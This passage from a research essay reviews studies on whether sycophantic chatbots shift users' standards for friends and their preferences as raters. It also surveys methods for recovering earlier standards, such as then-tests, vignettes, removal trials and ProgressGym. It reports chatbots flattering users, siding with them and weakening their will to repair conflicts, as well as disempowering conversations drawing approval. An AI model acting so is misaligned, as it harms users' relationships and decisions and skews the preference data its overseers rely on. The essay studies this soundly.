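Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. As evidence, they compare how well people felt understood by humans and by AI. The neutral group rated humans 0.56 points higher than AI, while the sycophantic group rated them only 0.13 points higher. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, but feeling understood by the chatbot did not account for it on its own.

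A moved standard would produce that pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers randomised which chatbot people used and could not randomise the gap. The gap depends partly on how well people feel understood by other humans, and anyone whose friendships are going badly will score low on both that and satisfaction, whatever their standard.

The friendships themselves may have got worse. People in the sycophantic group spent about as much time with others as those in the neutral group (d = −0.05), which is evidence against outright withdrawal, but they could have confided less during that time. In Study 3, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt less need to discuss their problem further, and a friendship may become less satisfying when one person stops confiding. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others,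 and its users reported stronger intentions to act on it. If they did, their friends may have noticed, but the researchers did not ask the friends.

Low mood, which might make someone rate everything lower, is a less likely explanation. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the others, and their emotional well-being over the three weeks was no different.

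They might instead have come to think less of the people they discussed. A chatbot that always takes the user's side could lower the user's opinion of a sister or a boss without changing the user's standards. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a further study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at seeing the other side. However, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in which a single sycophantic conversation made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The two findings are compatible, because someone can decline to apologise without blaming the other person more. Both concern one conversation, though,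 and resentment could build up over twelve. In the three-week study, the sycophantic group tended slightly to rate themselves above the specific people in their lives (d = 0.14, p = 0.08).

On this evidence, a shift in participants' standards is a reasonable explanation and mood is a poor one. The friendships may also have suffered real damage, or participants may have come to think less of their friends, and all three could be true at once. A fairly inexpensive way to separate them would be to have every participant watch the same recording of one stranger comforting another, before and after the three weeks, and rate how understanding the one giving comfort was. The recording stays the same and participants have no grudge against anyone in it, so if ratings fell in the sycophantic group but not in the neutral group, participants' standards would have shifted.

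### Taking AI away from people who use it

An experiment that gives people a chatbot measures the effect on new users, and people who have never used one are becoming hard to find. Zhao and colleagues therefore took AI away from existing users, as earlier researchers had done with social media. They recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States, 84% of whom used it mainly for productivity. They used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

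Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than among those who gave it up for a day. The two-week group also met more people in person (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). Their satisfaction with their social interactions rose by 0.14 more, but this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Neither their mood nor the time they spent working changed significantly.

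The rise in satisfaction is consistent with the result from Ibrahim and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about standards because these people's social lives had changed. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot. Someone can see more of other people and feel less lonely without changing their idea of good company. The trial is better evidence for the first step of the suspected loop, that AI changes people's surroundings. For these users, AI apparently did this by removing small occasions to talk.

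Two weeks after the break ended, the long-break group was still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This may not mean that the break itself had a lasting effect, because the long-break group also reported still using AI less, although the usage logs that some participants shared did not show a significant difference. Only 76% of the long-break group and 66% of the comparison group answered this last survey, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Participants also knew which group they were in, and the long break paid $80, while the short one paid less than $6.

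People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer showed a larger fall in loneliness, but their daily minutes of use made no difference. We would expect this pattern if the effects of AI build up over years. However, the researchers could not assign when people opened their accounts, so early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

Not all trials of repeated use point to harm. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2026 paper by De Freitas and colleagues, reports the opposite result for chatbots used as company. Zhao and colleagues note that longitudinal studies lasting a few weeks have found little change in psychological well-being. These findings need not conflict with a shift in standards. A chatbot could relieve loneliness one evening and also make dinner with a friend the next week seem a little flat. A scale that measures only loneliness or well-being could miss the second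 effect.

The trials are also short. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), earlier experiments had people chat for three to five weeks, and one had a control group, whose members used AI and the internet as usual. The paper also cites research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form, which would leave about two weeks of a three-week trial for the relationship to affect the user.

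### Whether raters' tastes move towards AI

Satisfaction with friends matters to the people concerned, but a reward model is trained on choices between answers. For training, it matters more whether people choose differently between a candid answer and a flattering one after months of using a chatbot.

People can favour flattery without any such drift. In Study 5, participants had three short exchanges with each chatbot, and more than half wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they did not rate its advice as more useful. A developer who trained a system on these choices would make it more sycophantic even if nobody's taste had changed.

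Ratings from real conversations show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, examines conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to judgements and actions that are not really their own. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations flagged as moderate or severe more often than to conversations in general, and this held for every type of disempowerment studied and across all subject areas. The researchers caution that each thumbs-up applied to a whole conversation, and that they could not know how the same user would have rated a less disempowering reply. In high-risk subject areas, popularity and the rate of disempowering conversations also tended to rise and fall together from month to month, but the researchers could not tell whether users were drawn to the disempowerment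 or to the subject. None of this is evidence of drift, which could only be found in such data by following the same users to see whether they rated these conversations more favourably over time.

The three-week trial comes closest to testing for drift. Participants rated their chatbot after each of twelve sessions. The chatbot ran on a fixed model and kept no memory of earlier conversations, but people felt slightly more understood by it as the weeks went on. This increase was steeper for the sycophantic chatbot than for the neutral one. Since the system was constant, the change probably came from the users. They may have grown fonder of its manner, learned to explain themselves better, or chosen easier topics. Other ratings, such as how good people felt afterwards, stayed flat or fell slightly, so the ratings did not generally move in the chatbot's favour. The Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast,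 became harsher towards the same models.

There is some evidence that people pick up AI's habits of speech. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a preprint reporting that words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release, and that people adopt a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure. In an experiment they also cite, people who wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate afterwards reported attitudes closer to that side. These are real effects of exposure, but people can use a word without preferring answers that contain it, just as many people say "reach out" but dislike it in an email.

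None of these studies establishes that raters' tastes move towards AI style with exposure. Ibrahim and colleagues could have tested this by offering Study 5's choice between chatbots to the participants of Study 4 at the end of their three weeks, rather than to newly recruited people. They would then have learned whether participants who had been flattered during those weeks chose flattery more often than those who had not.

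### How many people a decisive trial needs

The effects in these trials are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations, and a small trial will often miss them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

people. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the 80%. For d = 0.2 the answer is about 393 people per group. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample.

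| What the trial has to do | People per group at the end |
|---|---|
| Detect d = 0.2 in one comparison | 393 |
| Detect d = 0.1 in one comparison | 1,570 |
| Detect d = 0.2 in each of three comparisons, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm | 524 |
| Detect d = 0.2 when one in five of the no-AI group uses AI anyway, so that the visible difference shrinks to 0.16 | 614 |

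Each group needs 393 people to finish the trial, so if a fifth drop out, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, each group must start with 492 recruits. A null result would also be informative. If the two groups came out exactly equal, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.14, which would rule out most of the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues reported.

Zhao and colleagues' three-week trial had about 341 people per group, enough to detect an effect of roughly d = 0.21, or somewhat smaller effects for outcomes measured every week. They had planned for an effect of 0.3, which was optimistic given what they found. Results that barely reach significance also tend to overstate the true effect, since a slightly smaller estimate would not have passed the threshold. A prudent plan for the next trial would assume an effect below 0.2.

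A trial needs far more people to show that an effect differs between kinds of user. To detect an effect that is 0.2 larger among people under 25 than among older people, it needs about 785 people in each of four cells, or 3,140 in all. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, but with a sample the size of theirs, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

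The study would compare three groups: one using an ordinary assistant, one using a neutral assistant, and one keeping a diary for the same amount of time. Everyone would rate the same recordings and choose between the same pairs of answers at the start, at the end, and some months after the researchers withdrew the assistants. The researchers would also survey a friend of each participant to find out whether the friendship had changed from the friend's point of view.

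### What no trial has shown

Young people have already been using AI for far longer than any of these trials lasted. In the Gallup survey, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. The Express Tribune's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that 51% of people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends.

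None of the trials described here followed people for even a year, so it is not known whether the effects grow, level off or fade. They also randomised individuals, so they would miss a shift in a whole society's idea of a considerate reply, because it would affect the treatment and control groups alike. A participant who gives up chatbots for two weeks still has friends who use them and still reads text that AI helped to write. Liapis and Panagopoulos collect estimates that, by late 2024, people were using language models to help write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and as high as 24% in companies' press releases.

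Above all, no trial has shown an effect across generations, and an experiment of this kind cannot show one. Ibrahim and colleagues studied adults, who had learned what to expect of a friend before chatbots could hold a conversation. A child who confides in a chatbot from the age of eleven may never form those expectations, and a three-week break at twenty would not teach them. The Gallup researchers faced a similar problem with young people's ratings of their AI companions. They advised caution in comparing these with ratings of human friendships, because people may expect different things of each.

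Evidence about generations will have to come from slower studies. Researchers could save a set of conversations now and have each new group of eighteen-year-olds rate them. To test whether AI contributed to any drift in the ratings, they could compare places where children started using chatbots at different times, although such places differ in other ways too. Schools that already plan to give pupils an assistant could randomly assign them a more affirming or a more neutral version. Such a trial would still be possible once everyone uses AI, but it could only compare one kind of AI with another.

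## Recovering the earlier standard from records and living people

Even if the tests show that users find frank criticism harsher than they once did, and that chatbots are part of the reason, the developer still doesn't know what the earlier standard was. The best evidence is a judgement recorded at the time. Without one, the developer has to infer the standard from living people, by having them re-rate their own past, giving everyone the same case to judge, or taking the technology away for a while.

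### How ecologists rebuild a past state

Ecologists have the most practice at recovering lost baselines, and they try not to depend on memory. In *Unshifting the baseline* (2019), Rodrigues, Monsarrat and colleagues propose classifying each animal population by how far it is from the state it would be in if people had never affected it. They apply this to the bowhead whale, whose populations came under human pressure at different times and places, by combining ecological, historical and archaeological evidence. Their reference point is therefore a counterfactual rather than a date, much like the natural evolution of a person's preferences.

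More written evidence survives than one might expect. *New challenges for the Human Oceans Past agenda* lists logbooks, tithes and taxes, cargo lists, fishing statistics, laws, folklore and paintings. Where no written records exist, ecologists study remains. The ear bones of snapper, a coastal fish of New Zealand, add a little calcium carbonate each day, along with traces of the surrounding water. Estuaries contain more barium than the open sea, so a barium peak near the core of the bone suggests the fish grew up in an estuary.

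Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, ran a laser from the core towards the edge of 213 snapper ear bones. Sixty-three came from Māori refuse heaps, 20 from a 1975 government collection, and 130 from recent anglers. They then sorted the fish by the shape of their chemical histories into two groups, one with high barium early in life.

| Century | Fish | Share in the early-barium group |
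|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th | 15 | 80% |
| 15th | 43 | 95% |
| 17th–18th | 5 | 100% |
| 20th | 20 | 50% |
| 21st | 130 | 30% |

The researchers conclude that young snapper left the estuaries as changes in land use filled them with sediment, and that New Zealand's industrial revolution was the tipping point. They suggest that a return to the old behaviour would signal successful restoration, so the recovered baseline could serve directly as a target.

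Collecting this kind of evidence requires excavations and a specialised laboratory, and the results can still be ambiguous. The two groups of snapper overlap heavily, scoring 0.053 on a measure of separation where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly distinct ones. There are no ear bones from between the eighteenth century and 1975, so the date of the tipping point comes from the history of land use, not from the fish.

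Older evidence can also change the estimated baseline. Commercial catch records for black abalone, a Californian shellfish, begin when the animal was unusually plentiful. *Black abalone (Haliotis cracherodii) population structure shifts through deep time* compares them with shells from about 10,000 years of Native American fishing and finds that the historical stocks had reached sizes and densities not seen before. A manager who relied on the catch records alone would have mistaken a boom for the natural state. *Historical ecology reveals the “surprising” direction and extent of shifting baselines*, which covers research on the Florida manatee, also notes that baselines sometimes shift in the opposite direction from the usual one.

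### From a past state to a past judgement

Like the old trout counts, an ear bone shows what was there but not what people thought of it, and for alignment the missing evidence is usually of what people thought. A developer can read old forum posts to find out how blunt online advice was in 2015, but people may have put up with bluntness they disliked.

Some archives contain judgements. A law against fine-meshed nets, for example, suggests that somebody thought fishers were taking too many young fish. For AI, the closest equivalents are the guidelines developers gave to raters, teachers' comments on essays, and complaints to advice columns. Language models trained only on text from before a given date may help researchers search for such judgements or estimate missing ones. However, the people who wrote rules and complaints were seldom typical. If different kinds of document from the same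 year disagree, some may be unrepresentative, as when official guidelines praise frankness but most complaints are about rudeness.

### Asking an old question again

An old survey answer is better evidence, because the researchers know who answered, when, and the exact question they were asked. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is old preference data. Developers were already training language models on human comparisons before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the original pairs of answers still exist, new raters can judge them under the original instructions, and the difference between their choices and the original raters' choices is a direct estimate of how far preferences have moved.

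A new round of ratings costs little, but there is nothing to compare it with if nobody ran an earlier round. The comparison also fails if the two rounds use different kinds of raters, such as contractors in one country then and volunteers in another now. Matching raters on age, country and experience helps, as does including a few control pairs whose ranking should not change, such as a correct and an incorrect sum.

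Even a perfect repetition leaves open why the average changed. Three kinds of change can move it:

- An age effect is a change that comes with getting older.
- A period effect is a change that affects people of all ages at the same time.
- A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times.

Suppose researchers run surveys that ask adults aged 21 to 80 to rate from 0 to 10 how much they want a friend to tell them when they are wrong. Each survey has three age groups of equal size.

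| Year of birth | Average in 2010 | Average in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–1949 | 8 | no longer in the survey |
| 1950–1969 | 7 | 7 |
| 1970–1989 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990–2009 | not yet in the survey | 5 |
| All adults | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The average has fallen by one point although no group has changed its answer, because the oldest people have died or passed the age limit and younger people with a lower standard have taken their place. Political scientists call this generational replacement. A developer who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that individuals had come to want less frankness.

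A second explanation fits the table just as well. Perhaps every twenty years of ageing raises a person's answer by one point, and every twenty years of calendar time lowers everyone's by one point. The two effects cancel out as people age, so each group's answers stay level, but a fifty-year-old in 2030 answers one point lower than a fifty-year-old did in 2010.

No amount of extra data of this kind can settle the matter, because age equals the survey year minus the year of birth. Suppose

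answer = a × age + p × survey year + c × year of birth.

Adding any number k to a (the effect of each year of age) and to c (year of birth), and subtracting it from p (survey year), changes the predicted answer by k × (age + year of birth − survey year), which is always zero. Following the same people doesn't help, since they get a year older with each calendar year. Researchers can only choose between the explanations by assuming something from outside the data, for instance that ageing has no effect after thirty. A poor assumption won't produce a visibly bad fit, so researchers need to repeat the analysis under a different assumption to find out how much their conclusion depends on the first.

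The problem only affects straight-line trends. If people of every age suddenly changed their answers in 2023, that would be a period effect, because ages and birth years advance at the same rate every year. Researchers can recover the earlier standard without separating the three effects, since it was 7.0 in 2010 on either explanation. Separating them matters when deciding what would bring that standard back. If people formed their standards in childhood, removing chatbots from adults' lives in 2030 would do little. If something has been lowering everyone's answers since 2010, removing it might raise them at every age.

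### The then-test

When researchers suspect that people's standards have moved between two surveys, they can ask them to rate their past again. This is the then-test, which health researchers use to detect response shift. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, patients rated their health before surgery for a brain tumour and again six months later. Right after the second rating, they rated their condition before surgery once more. A nurse told them not to try to remember their old answers, but to say how that time looked to them now. The two later ratings should then share the same standard, which gives two simple differences:

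- Shift in the standard = re-rating of the past − original rating of the past.
- Change in the condition = rating of the present − re-rating of the past.

Suppose someone rates her friendships 7 out of 10 in 2026. In 2028, after two years with a very attentive chatbot, she rates her current friendships 5. She also re-rates her 2026 friendships, and gives those 5 as well. The shift in her standard is her new rating of the 2026 friendships minus her original one, 5 − 7 = −2, so she has become stricter. The change in her friendships is the difference between her two 2028 ratings, 5 − 5 = 0.

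The developer wants to apply the earlier standard to the present, which is the reverse of what the then-test does. In the example, subtracting the shift from today's rating gives 5 − (−2) = 7, so her present friendships still deserve a 7 by her 2026 standard. This calculation assumes that her standard moved by the same amount all along the scale. It is still safer than asking her what she would have said in 2026, because she would have to answer using a standard she may no longer have.

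The method takes each person a few minutes, and researchers can use it even when there was no first survey. In *Flourishing during stages of substance use recovery among members of The Phoenix*, members of an American community for people in recovery rated how they had felt on joining and how they felt now. The two ratings give an estimate of how much the members' lives had changed, but not of how far their standards had moved, because there was no original rating to subtract.

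This method relies on people's memories, which can be wrong. Suppose the woman with the chatbot has become only one point stricter, her friendships have become one point worse, and she now remembers 2026 as one point worse than it was. She will still answer 7, 5 and 5. People can also make the opposite error and remember a better past than the records support. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, a qualitative study of how people arrive at their answers, argues that the retrospective pretest replaces one set of biases with another.

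Health researchers have tried to limit the errors that faulty recall introduces. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee-ligament surgery, counts a shift as meaningful only if it covers at least 10% of the scale, because no valid method exists for separating changed standards from faulty recall. That threshold would exclude an effect as small as the 0.19-point gap in satisfaction between users of the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, which was about 3% of the 7-point scale. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* instead adjusted older hospital patients' re-ratings for recall bias, apparently the first attempt to do so, and concluded that the bias probably affects such patients.

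An easy way to check someone's memory is to include a few questions about the past whose answers were recorded at the time, such as how often they saw friends in a month when they kept a diary. Someone who gets those wrong may be wrong about the rest. Correct answers are only limited evidence that the rest is accurate, because a person can remember how often they had dinner with a friend and forget how much they enjoyed it.

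### Anchoring vignettes

The then-test relies on people remembering their own lives. An anchoring vignette avoids this by having everyone rate the same short description of an imaginary case. If two people rate it differently, they are probably using the scale differently, and researchers can correct their other answers accordingly.

Suppose users rate from 1 to 5 how honest their own assistant is, and how honest three imaginary assistants are when responding to a business plan with a serious flaw. One user answers as follows.

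| | 2026 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A praises the plan and never mentions the flaw | 1 | 2 |
| Assistant B praises the plan and mentions the flaw in the last line | 3 | 4 |
| Assistant C begins with the flaw | 5 | 5 |
| The user's own assistant | 3 | 3 |
| The user's own assistant, corrected | 4 | 3 |

The corrected score depends on where the user rates their own assistant relative to the three cases. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* uses this approach to turn a 5-point scale into a 7-point one. The score is 1 for a rating below A, 2 for level with A, 3 for between A and B, 4 for level with B, 5 for between B and C, 6 for level with C, and 7 for above C. In 2026 the user rated their assistant level with B, but by 2029 they rated it below B. The raw rating is 3 both times, so the developer's dashboard would show no change, even though the assistant has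 become less honest by the user's own comparison.

A falling standard could hide a loss in this way. The vignettes also show that the standard fell, because the user now rates A and B a point higher. No other method here measures both the change in the thing and the change in the standard without relying on memory, but this requires vignette ratings collected at the first date. Without them, vignettes can still compare groups alive today, such as heavy users and people who have never used a chatbot.

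The correction needs two assumptions, which *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* sets out for health surveys. The first, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the description as the same underlying case. People who have had an illness may picture it differently from those who have not. Similarly, someone with a companion chatbot may read "the assistant comforts the user" differently from someone who only uses AI for spreadsheets. Complete, saved transcripts would leave less room for different readings than summaries do.

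The second assumption is response consistency, meaning people judge the imaginary case and their own by the same criteria. A conscientious person may hold their own health to a higher standard than a stranger's. Users may likewise be more forgiving of an assistant they have grown fond of.

*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions against objective measures of mobility and cognition, among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed between countries, and age, sex and education drove the differences. This is a problem for comparing generations, though people within some countries did understand the cases in the same way. A developer could run a similar check by counting how often each user's assistant disagreed with them and comparing the count with the corrected scores.

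Some failures are visible in the answers. A respondent may give two cases the same mark, which can leave the corrected score undetermined, or put them in the wrong order by ranking A above B. If many people do this, the descriptions are probably unclear. Vignettes also make a survey longer and more tiring, so *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested pictures in place of text. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* used four cases for a five-point scale, one for each gap between neighbouring answers, and showed them in random order. The cases described fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life without naming a disease, because general descriptions are less likely to break the two assumptions.

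### Taking the technology away

In a removal trial, researchers pay people to stop using something and measure what they do and want afterwards. This is the least direct of these methods because nobody states an earlier standard, but it can show whether a preference depends on continued use.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The participants spent more time with family and friends and watching television alone. Their well-being improved, but they knew less about the news. Afterwards they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less. So part of the payment they would have demanded at the start to give up Facebook depended on their being current users. They may have lost a habit or discovered that life without Facebook was better than they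 had expected. In either case, how much people value a product while using it is a poor guide to what they would think of it after a break.

A later study found a small improvement in mood. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who deactivated for six weeks before the 2020 election with people who did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Exploratory analysis suggests that people over 35 drove the Facebook result. The Instagram result came mainly from women under 25, who had known much less adult life without the platform, so having known such a life may not be why the older Facebook users benefited.

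Recent trials have taken AI tools away from users. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to hide the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Other results moved up to fill the gap, and participants generally did not realise what the researchers had changed. On searches that would have shown a summary, people clicked through to ordinary websites 0.61 times per search when it was hidden and 0.38 times when it was shown. After two weeks, people without the summaries were as satisfied with their searches as the comparison group. If people had come to treat the summaries as a normal part of a good search, losing them should have lowered satisfaction, unless the survey was too crude to detect the drop. In a third group, the extension sent every search to Google's conversational AI mode. Many people in that group dropped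 out, and some tried to get round the extension.

The two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would give up AI assistants for $40 a week, so the people most attached to AI are missing. Two weeks after the break, the long-break group felt more competent and more autonomous than the comparison group, both by 0.18 standard deviations, although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Preferences might also take time to change, so a survey on the last day could miss the change. Zhao and colleagues used the $40 valuation to screen participants but report no second valuation at the end. The next trial could easily repeat the valuation, as the Facebook researchers did.

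A diary study is a much cheaper way to take a first look. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed ten South Korean knowledge workers, all frequent users of language models, through four working days without them. Ten people are too few to estimate an average effect, but their diaries can suggest questions for a larger survey.

Taking AI away does not return people to who they were before, since they may have lost skills in the meantime. *Study: How AI Use Worsens Problem-Solving Skills*, from the German technology site heise, reports an experiment in which 354 people worked on twelve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 and some alone. When the researchers switched the AI off for three more problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 73%. The AI group also skipped more of them (20% against 11%). In a second round with 667 people, the gap in problems solved was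 smaller, at 71% against 77%. If a short session can do this, people who have relied on AI for years may want it back because they now need it. Wanting it back would then be weak evidence that they would have chosen it in the first place. Testing skills before and after the break would show how far lost skills explain people's answers.

### Products that users wish did not exist

A removal trial usually takes the product away from one person while everyone else keeps it, which can badly distort the result. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues showed this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They asked more than 1,000 American college students to price four weeks of TikTok or Instagram under different conditions. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a randomly chosen sum might later become a real offer. The figures below are averages from *Product market traps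 in social media* (2026), a policy brief by Bursztyn and colleagues. A negative figure means students would pay to be rid of the platform.

| What happens to the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student gives it up and others keep it (users only) | $55 | $47 |
| The student gives it up while the researchers also ask the other participants to do so (users only) | $39 | $37 |
| All participants at the university give it up (users only) | −$24 | −$6 |
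| All participants at the university give it up (users and non-users) | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together, a situation Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap. These figures imply that four weeks without TikTok is worth $55 + $24 = $79 more to an average user if the other participants are off it too. Among Instagram users who stayed despite wishing that they and their network could leave, 76% gave fear of missing out as their main reason. As a check, the researchers also asked about digital maps, and only 5% of students would have preferred a world without them.

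The estimated size of the trap depends on how the question is asked. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform in the pricing exercise, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Four weeks without TikTok on one campus is a smaller and more familiar change than a world without it, which may explain part of the gap. College students are also unusually heavy users.

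This can happen without a shifted baseline. The students may know that they would prefer life without the platform, and their daily use would still look like approval. AI could produce the same pattern. A job applicant might wish that nobody used chatbots to write cover letters, but pay for one because the other applicants use them. That person would appear in usage figures and satisfaction scores as a contented customer. To detect this, a developer has to ask people what they want for themselves given what others do, and separately what they would want for everyone.

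### What to collect now

Many adults still remember working with people and confiding in them before chatbots could hold a conversation. They will be around for decades, but their memories will fade, and most of them will go on using AI. Reaching people who hardly use it is more urgent, since they are already becoming hard to find.

**Dated preference data.** Developers should keep the individual choices as well as the reward model trained on them, because nobody can recover the choices from the model's scores. Each record needs the date, the full text of both answers, the instructions, and the rater's year of birth and history of AI use. Developers should also keep absolute ratings, since comparisons between answers don't show whether raters have become stricter or more lenient overall. *Biodiversity isn't measured in tons* criticises conservation schemes that measure all later change against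 a single year, which may have been unusual. A preference survey run only in the week of a chatbot scandal would have the same defect, so it is better to collect the first data in several rounds over a year or more.

Researchers should recruit a comparison group of people who use little or no AI, have them judge the same material as everyone else, and stay in contact with them. If any of them later start using AI, their earlier judgments will be on record. People who avoid AI in 2026 are not a random sample, and some avoid it on principle, so the survey should ask for their reasons. It should also record who refuses to take part. None of the 73 studies of environmental baselines that Soga and Gaston reviewed had compared the people who answered with those who did not.

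Researchers should show a fixed set of saved answers and vignettes to new samples of people every year or two, keeping the original wording. If they find a better wording, they can use both versions in one round to see how the responses differ. They should keep part of the set private, because a developer who trains on it would produce assistants that imitate the saved answers, and raters would no longer be seeing those answers fresh. In each round, researchers can also ask people to re-rate an earlier year and to give a few facts from that year that can be checked against records.

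Data collected in 2026 will not show what people wanted before AI. Chatbot Arena voters were already becoming stricter between 2023 and 2024, and everyone who answers now has had four years to get used to chatbots. A developer who called the 2026 answers "the original standard" would repeat the mistake of Pauly's young scientists, who took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the baseline.

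## Recovering the earlier standard with language models trained on old text

A historically bounded model is a language model trained only on text written before a stated date. It will answer questions that people at the time were never asked. No pollster asked people in 1930 how frank a friend should be, for example. If the model's answers were accurate, a developer could use them to estimate the earlier standard. Studying the effects of chatbots would require a date before November 2022, but most researchers have gone back much further, to 1930 or earlier.

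### Why instructions do not remove later knowledge

Telling a modern model to speak as someone from 1930 would be much cheaper than training a model on old text. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested similar instructions by giving three modern models an earlier cutoff date. When a question was directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. They succeeded only 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer but did not appear in the question. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, but models tended to answer 2021, because the pandemic delayed the Games.

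Models that reason at length before answering did better, succeeding 48% to 72% of the time. Better instructions also help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. On questions of the Olympic kind, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 51% to 66%. Telling it to think step by step lowered the share to 25%, perhaps because going over the subject brought up later facts. In a simpler test, they asked another model whether historical events had happened, with the cutoff set at or before each event. Even with the best instructions, it wrongly answered yes about one time in ten.

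Questions about moral opinions are more like the Olympics question than the one about the president. A modern model's answers about married women's work draw on decades of later law, argument and experience, so there is no single fact it could leave out. At best, it would describe what people thought in 1930 as understood in 2026.

Further training on old text helps a modern model imitate period style. According to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), a model trained this way wrote prose that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real period prose. A model trained from scratch only on old text has no later knowledge to suppress, if the text is dated correctly.

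### ProgressGym's models of nine centuries

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) brought the idea into alignment research with *ProgressGym*. They worried that systems aligned to present preferences would reinforce moral mistakes that people have not yet noticed. To test methods that might avoid this, they built models to represent people from each century from the 13th to the 21st. They took two sizes of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and trained a separate copy of each on each century's text, making 18 models.

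They measured each model's values with 5,104 questions, including moral dilemmas and items from questionnaires about morality and worldviews. The answers gave a score on each of 19 dimensions. To compare two models, the researchers treated their scores as lists of numbers a and b and calculated the cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + a₁₉b₁₉) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's scores. The result is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions. Doubling every score in one list leaves it unchanged, so this measure would miss a uniform rise in strictness, as comparisons between answers do.

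ProgressGym sets an alignment method three tasks, each of which moves forward one century at a time:

- In PG-Follow, the method receives the preferences of each century's model and has to keep an AI system's values close to them.
- PG-Predict provides the same kind of information but rewards closeness to the values of later centuries.
- PG-Coevolve lets the influence run both ways. The AI system learns from the stand-in for humans, and the stand-in is then trained on the AI system's output. The score depends on how the stand-in's values develop compared with the historical sequence.

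PG-Coevolve is a small simulation of the suspected loop. Qiu and colleagues compared realigning the system to each new century's preferences with aligning it to a forecast based on past trends. Neither approach was consistently better. When both used direct preference optimisation, the better forecasting method scored 38.96 on PG-Coevolve against 36.65 for realignment, but realignment scored higher on PG-Predict, 31.68 to 30.07. The researchers call these results exploratory.

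These models are not limited to the knowledge of their period, because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text before it was trained on any 13th-century writing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve also count movement towards later values as progress. If people had gradually got used to something worse, a method that predicted the decline would score well. Someone trying to recover an earlier standard would instead use the models as evidence of what people valued at a given date, which requires the dates to be reliable.

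### Talkie and the difficulty of dating text

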